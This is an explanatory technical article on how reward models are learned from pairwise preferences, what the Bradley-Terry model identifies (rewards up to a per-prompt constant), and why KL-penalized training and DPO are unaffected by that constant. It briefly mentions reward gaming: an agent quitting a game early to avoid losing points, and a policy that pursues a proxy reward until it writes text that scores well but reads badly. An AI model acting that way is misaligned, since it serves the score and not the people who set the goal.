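# What Preference Data Identify in a Reward Function, and What Absolute Reward Scores Mean

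## What is a reward score, and how is it learned from comparisons?

A reward score is a number that a program gives to a language model's answer, with higher numbers for better answers. Developers use these scores to train chat assistants, choose among several drafts of an answer, filter training data and compare systems. The program is usually a neural network trained on choices between two answers to the same request. These choices don't assign a value to any single answer, so it is unclear how much a score means on its own.

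### Prompts, policies and rewards

A prompt, written x, is a request to a language model, and a response, written y, is one answer to it. The model assigns probabilities to all possible responses and samples from them, so the same prompt can produce different responses. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy in which the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. A reward function r(x, y) is any rule that assigns a number to a prompt and response together, and training shifts the policy towards responses with higher numbers.

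A designer can write the reward function for a board game by hand, with a point for a win and nothing for a loss. This is harder for most tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic. It also describes cases where a hand-written reward went wrong, such as an agent that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Good conversation is at least as hard to put into a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking; another sympathizes first and then suggests a single practice run. Most readers will prefer one of these replies, but few could write down the rule behind their preference.

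Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by learning the reward function from judgments. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preferences between its responses and use them to fit a reward model, a trained network that computes a reward function. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

People are asked to compare two responses to the same prompt partly because judging is easier than writing. People who could not produce a good answer can often recognize one, and Lambert counts this among the main reasons the method works. Comparing also tends to be easier than rating. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes comparisons as often more reliable than directly assigned scores. Someone who rates responses from 1 to 5 has to apply the same standard across hundreds of unrelated prompts,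 which comparing two responses doesn't require. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that pairs are convenient because they fit directly into existing statistical models of choice.

A recorded choice shows only that the labeller preferred one response to the other. Lambert points out that both may be correct or both wrong. People also pick answers for being longer or more confident. Some interfaces record how strongly the labeller preferred one side. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale running from one response to the other, but the researchers reduced each rating to a plain choice before training the reward model.

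### From choices to scores

The usual route from choices to numbers is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each item i has a hidden positive strength p_i, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons in four. If we write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, the model for two responses to a prompt becomes

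P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a gap between scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a value close to 1. Suppose the two responses score 2 and 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so the model predicts that about 73 judgments in 100 will favor the first response. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the gap.

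The model treats disagreement between judges as random. This is a simplification, since two people may disagree because they want different things. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the model as a local approximation to a more complex process.

To build the reward model, developers usually start from a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. The network reads the prompt and response together, and the new layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token (the last unit of text). For each recorded pair the network scores the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r, and training reduces the loss

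−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313, if the labeller chose the response with score 2, and −log 0.269, or 1.313, if the labeller chose the other. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.269 in the first case, where training widens the gap, and 0.731 in the second, where training narrows it. If 73.1% of labellers choose the response with score 2, these two effects balance at a gap of 1. The gap therefore encodes the share of judgments that each response wins, at least when the data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough to fit them.

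Labellers sometimes rank more than two responses. Lambert recounts that for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Both responses in a pair still answer the same prompt, so the loss has no term that compares responses to different prompts. It also requires no label for how good a response is on its own.

### What the scores are for

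The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy. According to Lambert, chat services often use related techniques in their more expensive tiers, where they use extra computation on each answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The trouble is that the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that pursues the proxy far enough can end up writing text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the language model from which training starts. For each prompt the policy π then maximizes

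average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under the reference policy, taken over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

A small example shows how the reward and the divergence penalty trade off. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with scores 2 and 1, and the reference policy chooses each half the time, for an average score of 1.5. A policy that chooses the better response 90% of the time averages 1.9, at a divergence of 0.368. With β = 0.1, this policy gains 0.4 points and incurs a penalty of 0.037. With β = 2, the penalty is 0.736, which exceeds the gain. The size of the gap between the scores therefore matters for this objective, whereas best-of-n would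 pick the same response even if the scores were 2 and 1.99.

Developers also use scores to filter training data. In rejection sampling, they generate several responses to each of many prompts, keep the ones with high scores and train the language model on those. They can keep either the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. Lambert illustrates both rules with five prompts and four responses to each, keeping five responses in total. The first rule keeps responses with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The second keeps responses with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so the third prompt supplies two training examples and the fifth supplies none. The first rule compares only scores of responses to the same prompt (within-prompt comparisons), while the second, pooled selection, relies on comparing scores of responses to different prompts (cross-prompt comparisons).

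Finally, people use scores as grades. A developer might discard every response below some threshold, or sort prompts by score to find the subjects an assistant handles worst. Both practices treat the score as an absolute measure of quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions against this for reward models trained on comparisons, because such a model is "not an absolute measurement device", and recommends checking the model on held-out pairs and on how it behaves in use.

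### Pairs, ratings and judges

That caution applies to reward models trained on pairs of responses, but others are trained on ratings. Someone rates each response by itself, perhaps from 1 for an unhelpful or incorrect answer to 5 for an excellent one, and the network learns to predict the rating. In mathematics, the label can record whether the final answer is right. Lambert describes outcome reward models of this kind, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct without needing a second solution to the same problem.

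Data collected as absolute ratings can still produce a reward model trained only on comparisons. UltraFeedback followed a common recipe, pairing the top-rated of several responses to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Training on those pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss uses only which response was rated higher, not the ratings themselves. Similarly, a model trained to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones to the same problem learns from comparisons, even though the correctness labels are absolute.

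An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare responses, and it may have had no special training for the task. The judging prompt for MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, contains instructions to compare two answers on qualities such as accuracy and depth, then pick one or declare a tie. It also includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers. With other prompts, the judge grades a single response. Because judges cost less than people, developers also use them to produce preference data, so a reward model trained on pairs may have learned its preferences from an LLM judge.

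### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

All of these graders output numbers, and psychologists have long debated what arithmetic is meaningful on numbers like these. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured, and its members still disagreed when it delivered its final report in 1940. In response, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* to classify scales by how much their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose. His classification is still widely used, though measurement theorists have disputed parts of it.

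An ordinal scale fixes only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show who finished ahead of whom, but not by how much. Changing the labels on an ordinal scale loses no information as long as the order stays the same.

An interval scale also fixes the relative size of differences, but its zero is a convention. Celsius is the standard example. The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the rise from 20 °C to 25 °C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

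On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, and only the unit is a matter of choice. A two-meter plank is twice as long as a one-meter plank, whether they are measured in meters or feet.

Different uses of reward scores require different things of the scale. Best-of-n needs only the order of the scores for responses to one prompt. Training with a KL penalty also needs the sizes of the gaps between those scores. Saying that one response is twice as good as another requires a true zero as well. Ratings from 1 to 5 give an order, but treating the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 2 to 3 is a further assumption. Stevens saw no point in forbidding averages of such numbers, which are often useful, but warned that the averages mislead to the extent that the steps are unequal.

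*Basic Measurement Theory*, by Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, proves that the positive strengths in the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choices form a ratio scale. Reward scores are the logarithms of those strengths, so the model determines the differences between scores but not their zero point. The proof concerns a single set of objects in which every pair has its own preference probability. The responses to one prompt can form such a set, but when responses to a second prompt are added, many of the pairs have no preference data.

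Suppose a reward model gives 3.1 to a recipe for lentil soup and 1.4 to a proof about prime numbers, each a response to its own prompt. The logistic function converts the gap of 1.7 into a probability of 0.846, just as it converted a gap of 1 into 0.731. But no labeller ever chose between that recipe and that proof, so what does the gap between their scores mean?

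## Which reward functions predict exactly the same preferences?

When labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, the gap between the soup recipe's score and the proof's score has no fixed meaning. A developer could add 10 points to the score of every response to the soup prompt, and the reward model would predict each recorded choice exactly as well as before. A change to the scores leaves the predictions the same if and only if it shifts all responses to the same prompt by the same amount. Both directions have short proofs.

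### Shifting the scores for one prompt

Suppose a reward function gives the two responses to prompt A scores of 2 and 1, and the two responses to prompt B scores of 0.5 and −1. The gaps are 1 and 1.5, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that labellers will choose the higher-scoring response with probability σ(1) = 0.731 for A and σ(1.5) = 0.818 for B.

Now add 4 to both scores for B, making them 4.5 and 3. The gap is still 1.5, the probability is still 0.818, and nothing changes for A. The training loss and the best-of-n choices also stay the same.

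Decisions about the whole pool of four responses do change. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses keeps both responses to A before the shift and both responses to B after it. One response passes a threshold of 1.5 before the shift, and three pass after it. The average score for B rises from −0.25 to 3.75, while the average for A stays at 1.5, so a developer looking for the prompt the assistant handles worst would pick A instead of B.

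Adding between 0.5 and 3 to B's original scores makes the top two the better response to each prompt. No shift can select B's worse response ahead of its better one. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a proposed test of reward models for data selection, therefore separates how many places each prompt gets from the order in which its responses fill them. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores can change only the number of places. The paper also shows that such constants can move the between-prompt share, the fraction of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, to any value from 0 up to (but not including) 1. In the example, adding 1.75 to B's original scores makes the two prompts' average scores equal and the share 0, while adding 100 makes the share 0.9998.

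The general proof takes one line. Let r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is any function of the prompt. Then for any two responses to x,

r'(x, y1) − r'(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The reward gap between the two responses is the same, so the logistic function σ returns the same preference probability. The term c(x) can take any value for each prompt, such as the prompt's length, its difficulty or a random number.

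Asking labellers to rank many responses doesn't remove this freedom. The Plackett–Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the responses still unranked. Adding c(x) to every response's reward multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by e^c(x), which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this as its Lemma 1. A full ranking of nine responses therefore contains no information about c(x), and neither does a single pair.

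### Why no other change goes unnoticed

Suppose that two reward functions r and r' give the same probability for every pair of responses to a prompt x. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so two different gaps can't produce the same probability. Its inverse, log(p / (1 − p)), recovers the gap from the probability p. The gaps must therefore agree:

r'(x, y1) − r'(x, y2) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

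Rearranging gives

r'(x, y1) − r(x, y1) = r'(x, y2) − r(x, y2).

The left side is how much the two functions differ at y1, and the right side is how much they differ at y2. Since y1 and y2 can be any two responses to x, the difference is the same for all of them, so it is a prompt constant c(x) that can depend only on x. Two reward functions are therefore equivalent, meaning they predict the same within-prompt preferences, exactly when r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

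The inverse also shows that once we choose any score for one response to each prompt, the probabilities determine the scores of the others. The better response to A must score log(0.731 / 0.269) = 1 more than the worse one, so it scores 2 if the worse one scores 1, and 51 if the worse one scores 50.

This theorem compares two sets of predictions, so it is true however people behave. We can conclude that preference data identify people's own reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, only if their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward function and we have enough judgments to estimate the choice probabilities accurately.

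The theorem also covers only comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that scores can't be shifted freely in this way when a model is trained to match ratings. If the four responses had ratings equal to their original scores, adding 4 to B would raise the squared error on each of its responses from 0 to 16 but leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged.

### Which pairs labellers have to compare

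The proof assumed a probability for every pair of responses to a prompt, but it also works with fewer pairs. Suppose labellers compare y1 with y2 and y2 with y3, but never y1 with y3. The first comparison forces r' − r to be the same at y1 and y2, and the second forces it to be the same at y2 and y3, so there is still only one constant. If the reward for y1 is 1 higher than for y2, and the reward for y2 is 1.5 higher than for y3, then the gap between y1 and y3 is 2.5. The model therefore predicts that labellers would prefer y1 to y3 with probability 0.924, although nobody compared them. For n responses, n − 1 pairs are enough if they link all the responses together.

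If the compared pairs don't link all the responses to a prompt, a developer can add a different constant to the scores of each linked group without changing the predicted preferences. For example, if labellers compare only y1 with y2 and y3 with y4, the developer could add one amount to the scores of y1 and y2 and another to those of y3 and y4. The data therefore don't determine which of the four responses is best, because either pair could score above the other.

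Gaps like this are common in real datasets. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, according to *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The usual recipe compares only two of them, which leaves three groups (the compared pair and each of the two unused responses) and therefore three unidentified constants per prompt. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a typical preference dataset with N responses has only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears once.

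A reward model still scores responses that nobody compared, because the same network scores every response and what it learns from some affects its scores for others. Those scores depend partly on the network's design and features, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### When the best-fitting scores are finite

The links between responses determine whether unlimited data would determine the gaps between their scores. With a limited number of judgments, there may be no best-fitting scores. Suppose 10 labellers compare two responses and 7 choose y1. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), meaning the scores that make the observed choices most probable, has a gap of log(7/3) = 0.847. But if all 10 choose y1, a larger gap always fits better. The total loss falls from 3.13 at a gap of 1 to 0.067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00045 at a gap of 10, and never reaches a minimum. Butler and Whelan explain in *The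 existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that, more generally, some data give estimated probabilities of 0 or 1, which no finite scores can produce.

In 1957, L. R. Ford Jr found the condition that rules this out. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one in the other group. *Grouped sparse paired comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model* (2011) gives an equivalent condition, that a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other (the graph of wins is "strongly connected"). Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) prove in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that the condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique finite estimate of the scores, once some rule has fixed their zero point.

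Ford's condition is stronger than requiring comparisons to link all the responses, and it can fail even when the choices are consistent and cover every pair. Suppose labellers judge each pair among three responses once, choosing y1 over y2, y2 over y3 and y1 over y3. No finite estimate exists, because no chain of wins leads from y3 back to y1. If they had instead chosen y3 over y1, their choices would form a cycle, and the estimate would exist, with all three scores equal. A researcher can make sure in advance that the comparisons link all the responses, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that checking Ford's condition requires the results.

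A dataset with one judgment per pair and one pair per prompt fails Ford's condition for every prompt, since the rejected response has no wins. If each response had its own freely adjustable score, training would push the gap between the two scores in every pair towards infinity. In practice, the scores stay finite because one network produces them all and training stops. Hong and colleagues found that, in two models with 3 billion parameters, the distance between the network's internal states for chosen and rejected responses kept growing during training. The size of a score gap may therefore partly reflect how long the model trained.

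Another way to get finite scores is to start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which scores are plausible before any judgments are collected. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues recommend this for ranking student essays when comparisons are few, because the ordinary estimates can become unstable (*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, 2026). But a prior can also hide the fact that no comparisons link some groups of items. If every score has the same normal prior centered on zero, the most probable scores in each unlinked group average exactly zero, even if one group is much better than another. The scores then appear to be on a common scale when they are not.

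### How weaker assumptions enlarge the set

The equivalence r + c(x) relies on knowing how noisy the labellers are. As Sun and colleagues spell out, the model assumes that each labeller perceives the value of a response with some error and picks the response that seems better. It also assumes that the difference between the errors for two responses follows the standard logistic distribution. The fixed spread of that distribution sets the unit of the scores, so a gap of 1 always means a 0.731 probability that the labeller picks the higher-scoring response.

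A different noise distribution gives different gaps. If the difference between the errors follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the probabilities 0.731 and 0.818 correspond to gaps of 0.616 and 0.906. The gap for B is then 1.47 times the gap for A, instead of 1.5 times. It would be hard to tell from choices which distribution is right. For the chain of three responses above, with the same two probabilities, the normal model predicts 0.936 for the uncompared pair instead of 0.924. Detecting that difference would take well over a thousand judgments of the pair.

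The amount of noise may also vary between prompts. Labellers might judge arithmetic more consistently than poetry. Sun and colleagues model a labeller's ability as a number that multiplies the gap. At zero the labeller chooses at random, and as the number grows the labeller approaches perfect accuracy. They use one number throughout, but if it can depend on the prompt, as k(x), the choice probabilities determine only the product of k(x) and the gap. The probability of 0.731 for prompt A fits a gap of 1 with k = 1, a gap of 0.5 with k = 2, or a gap of 10 with k = 0.1.

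To find the equivalent functions, suppose r with precision k(x) and r' with precision k'(x) give the same probabilities. Then k'(x) times each gap in r' equals k(x) times the same gap in r. Every gap in r' is therefore the gap in r multiplied by a(x) = k(x) / k'(x), and so

r'(x, y) = a(x) · r(x, y) + c(x).

If a prompt has only two responses, the gap between their scores can now be any size. With three or more, the ratios between gaps are still fixed. For example, if a third response to prompt A scores −1, the prompt's three scores are 2, 1 and −1. The gaps are 1 and 2, and every equivalent function makes the lower gap twice as large as the upper one. In Stevens's terms, each prompt has an interval scale with its own zero and its own unit. How much the prompt scale a(x) varies in practice is an empirical question.

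Now suppose labellers never make mistakes, so the data contain only a correct ranking of the responses to each prompt. Any two reward functions that produce the same rankings fit equally well. For each prompt, a strictly increasing transformation turns one function's scores into the other's, and the transformation can differ between prompts.

| Assumption | Equivalent reward functions | Fixed within a prompt | Scores equivalent to 2, 1, −1 |
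|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic noise of known size | r(x, y) + c(x) | Sizes of gaps | 6, 5, 3 |
| Logistic noise that may vary in size by prompt | a(x) · r(x, y) + c(x), with a(x) > 0 | Ratios of gaps | 5, 3, −1 |
| Error-free rankings only | Any strictly increasing transformation for each prompt | Order | 100, 3, 2.9 |

Perfect labels are consistent with more reward functions than noisy ones because the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from how often labellers disagree, and perfect labellers never disagree. A single choice doesn't reveal the size of the gap either, so Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank comparisons by preference strength, using other signals such as how quickly a labeller answers. They note that, under suitable assumptions, these rankings identify the reward function up to a linear transformation. The rankings can restore information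 about the relative sizes of gaps, but not about c(x), because a preference's strength is itself a gap.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a general framework that explains why the sets grow. For any source of data, reward functions belong to the same group if they would produce the same data. If one kind of data can be computed from another, it can merge the other's groups but never split them. For example, the correct ranking can be computed from the choice probabilities, since the better response is the one with a probability above one half, so rankings can't distinguish functions that give the same probabilities. In the same framework, the ambiguity is harmless for a decision if all the functions in a group lead to the same result. It is harmless for best-of-n even when the data contain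 only rankings, but not for choosing the top two responses from the pool of A and B, even when the noise is known.

### One constant for the model, or one for each prompt

Statistics texts, such as *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022), usually describe the ambiguity in the Bradley–Terry model as a single constant added to every score, which is correct for a fixed list of items whose comparisons link them all. Sun and colleagues cite an online arena in which people compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. Those comparisons identify the difference between any two models' scores, but not the constant added to all of them.

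Preference data for reward models form a separate list for each prompt. Hong and colleagues describe a Bradley–Terry model for each one, with a single network representing them all. With 10,000 prompts, there are 10,000 free constants instead of one.

The ambiguity would be much weaker if comparisons linked all four responses in the example. The data would then fix three gaps and leave only one constant undetermined, which would have to be added to every score. Adding 4 would give 6 and 5 for A and 4.5 and 3 for B. All four would pass the threshold of 1.5, so the threshold would still be arbitrary, but both responses to A would still rank above both responses to B. With separate prompts, the data fix only two gaps, so the ranking across prompts is arbitrary too.

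The phrase "up to an additive constant" can hide this difference. Sun and colleagues use it for their result that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural reward model converges to the true reward. They treat each prompt and response together as one item, and labellers may compare items with different prompts. Their bound applies to the difference in reward between the two items compared. If both items always share a prompt, the bound covers only differences within a prompt, and one can still add a function of the prompt to the reward unless features shared across prompts rule this out. Their argument about rankings requires the learned scores to order any two items correctly, including items with different prompts, so the scores can differ from the true reward only by the same increasing transformation for every prompt. Under that condition, B's responses could never overtake A's.

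Statisticians fix a free constant by normalization, a rule that picks one function from the equivalent set. They usually make the scores sum to zero or set one item's score to zero. Wu and colleagues recommend the sum rule because it minimizes the total variance of the estimated scores, whereas a poorly chosen reference item can make all the other scores more uncertain. The lower variance is a good reason to report scores this way, but it is not evidence about which prompt has the better responses.

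With many prompts, a normalization has to fix a constant for each prompt, and different rules rank the pooled responses differently. Making the scores for each prompt sum to zero gives 0.5 and −0.5 for A and 0.75 and −0.75 for B, so the better response to B ranks first. Setting the best response to each prompt to zero makes the two better responses tie. The better response to A ranked first in the original scores. All three sets of scores predict that the better response is preferred with probability 0.731 for A and 0.818 for B.

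## Why does the prompt constant leave the best policy unchanged?

A developer who trains a language model on reward scores doesn't have to choose between these normalizations, because they all lead to the same best policy. A policy determines the answers to a prompt but doesn't affect which prompts arrive. If every answer to a prompt scores 4 points more, every policy scores 4 points more on that prompt, so the best policy doesn't change.

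The KL penalty makes the converse true. For a given penalty, two reward functions lead to the same best policy only if they differ by a prompt constant. The proof starts from a formula for the best policy.

### The policy that maximizes the penalized reward

For a single prompt x, the training objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

The first sum is the policy's average reward and the second is its KL divergence from the reference policy. Since r equals β · log(exp(r/β)), the two sums combine into one:

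J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)]).

The quantity in square brackets is a positive weight for each response. These weights need not sum to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Their sum is the partition function, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and dividing by it gives a policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

If we replace each weight by Z(x) · π*(y|x), the objective becomes

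J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. So π* is the only best policy, and its value is β · log Z(x). *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for this argument, including that Z(x) is finite, which is true whenever the scores have an upper limit.

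Suppose β = 1, the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and the responses score 1 and 0. The weights are 0.5 · e = 1.359 and 0.5, so Z is 1.859 and π* chooses the first response with probability 0.731. This matches the Bradley–Terry probability σ(1) only because β is 1 and the reference policy favors neither response.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. At the optimum, r − β · log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving a little probability from one response to another would raise the objective. In the example, this difference is 1 − 0.380 for the first response and 0 + 0.620 for the second. Both equal 0.620, which is log Z.

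### Adding a prompt constant

Adding c(x) to r(x, y) multiplies every weight, and therefore their sum Z(x), by exp(c(x)/β). This factor cancels when each weight is divided by Z(x), so π* stays the same. In the example, adding 4 to both scores raises the weights to 74.2 and 27.3 and Z to 101.5, but the first response still has a probability of 0.731. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves the general result as Lemma 2.

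*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. A prompt constant multiplies all the likelihoods by the same factor, so the posterior doesn't change.

A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts and may be unable to match π* on all of them. Even then, adding c(x) to the reward raises every policy's average objective over prompts by the same amount, the average of c(x). The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change, and neither does the best policy the network can represent. The same argument works for any penalty that doesn't depend on the reward, not only the KL divergence. For example, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves the same result for a bonus given to policies that spread their probability widely.

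### Why only a prompt constant has this property

Suppose two reward functions r and r' have the same best policy π*, with the same β and the same reference policy. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The same equation is true of r', with its own partition function Z'(x). Subtracting one from the other removes the term with the policies and leaves

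r'(x, y) − r(x, y) = β · log Z'(x) − β · log Z(x).

The right side depends only on the prompt, so the two reward functions are equivalent.

The proof requires a reference policy that gives every response a positive probability. If the reference policy never produces some response, any policy that does produce it has an infinite divergence from the reference, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. The best policy would avoid that response whether its reward were −1,000 or 1,000, so we could not infer the response's reward from the policy. Language models usually give every response a positive probability because their output layer gives every token some probability, although some sampling methods cut off the least likely tokens.

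The proof also requires a fixed β. Yamashita and colleagues point out that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Scores of 10 and 0 with β = 10 give the same probability, 0.731, as scores of 1 and 0 with β = 1. Someone who knows the policy but not β can therefore recover the reward only up to a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

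Preference data that identify the reward up to a prompt constant therefore contain exactly the information that penalized training needs. Rankings alone would not be enough. Scores of 1 and 0 rank two responses in the same order as scores of 10 and 0, but with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the best policy chooses the first response 73.1% of the time when its score is 1 and 99.995% of the time when its score is 10.

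### What changes without the penalty

If β is zero, a policy is optimal whenever it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. The order of the other responses, and how far they score below the top, don't matter. Suppose three responses score 2, 1 and −1, and we change the scores to 2, −5 and 1.9. With β = 0, the best policy always picks the first response, before and after the change. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third, the best policy picks the first response 70.5% of the time before the change and 52.5% after.

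The penalized optimum also never gives a response zero probability. In the example with two responses, if a policy always picks the first one, moving a probability of 0.001 to the second lowers the average reward by 0.001 but lowers the divergence by 0.0079. Moving a smaller probability makes the reduction in divergence even larger relative to the reduction in reward.

The penalty also matters when all the responses have the same score. With a penalty, only the reference policy is optimal, but without one, every policy is. Skalse and colleagues recall a well-known consequence of the case without a penalty, which is that any observed policy is consistent with a reward of zero everywhere, unless we also assume that the policy uses all the optimal responses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows a similar contrast in problems with several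 steps. An optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal, while a policy that chooses better actions more often, without always choosing the best, determines the reward more narrowly.

### The best attainable value

Adding c(x) to the scores raises every policy's value by c(x), including the best attainable value, β · log Z(x). The gap between each policy's value and the best value therefore does not change. The table shows this for three policies, with β = 1, a uniform reference policy and scores of 1 and 0.

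| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence | Value | Shortfall | Value after adding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.120 | 4.5 |
| Best policy π* | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 | 4.620 |
| Always the first response | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 | 4.307 |

The shortfall equals β · KL(π ‖ π*). *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states this identity as a lemma for the average over prompts. A network that can't match π* on every prompt therefore does best by minimizing its average KL divergence from π*.

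When scores are learned from comparisons, the best attainable value includes the arbitrary prompt constant. The value is more informative when something other than comparisons fixes the zero point of the scores. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) considers mathematics problems where a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. With β = 1, the best attainable value is 0.159 if the reference policy solves the problem 10% of the time, 0.620 at 50% and 0.935 at 90%. A higher value therefore means the problem is easier for the reference policy. The paper estimates the value by sampling answers from that policy.

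### The implicit reward

The formula for π* is older than chat assistants. The contribution of *Direct Preference Optimization* was to use it backwards. Any policy π is the best policy for the reward function

r_π(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

which is the policy's implicit reward. A developer can insert this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning:

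−log σ(β · log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x))).

The full expression for the reward also contains β · log Z(x), and computing Z(x) exactly would mean summing over every possible response. But β · log Z(x) is a prompt constant, so the loss can be computed without it.

Leaving out the term doesn't restrict which preferences the method can represent. The paper proves that every set of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one implicit reward. Subtracting β · log Z(x) from any member of the set gives this reward. It is unique because if r and r + c(x) were the implicit rewards of two policies π and π', then π'(y|x) would equal π(y|x) · exp(c(x)/β) for every response. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so exp(c(x)/β) must be 1 and c(x) must be 0. The implicit reward is thus the normalized member of the set, with Z(x) = 1. Under this reward, the best attainable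 value of the KL-penalized objective is β · log 1, or zero.

The condition Z(x) = 1 involves all possible responses, while the training data usually contain only two for each prompt. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the two compared responses a probability of 0.2 and all other responses a total of 0.6. With β = 1, one policy that fits a reward gap of 1 between the two gives them probabilities of 0.292 and 0.108, for implicit rewards of 0.380 and −0.620, and leaves 0.6 for the rest. Another policy gives them 0.074 and 0.027, for implicit rewards of −1 and −2. The loss is the same for both policies, but the second produces some other response about 90% of the time.

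The implicit rewards of these two policies differ by more than a prompt constant, which is possible because no comparison links the pair to the other responses. According to Lambert, training with this loss often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and its practical effects are not well understood. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes adding a penalty that keeps the total probability of the compared responses close to its original level.

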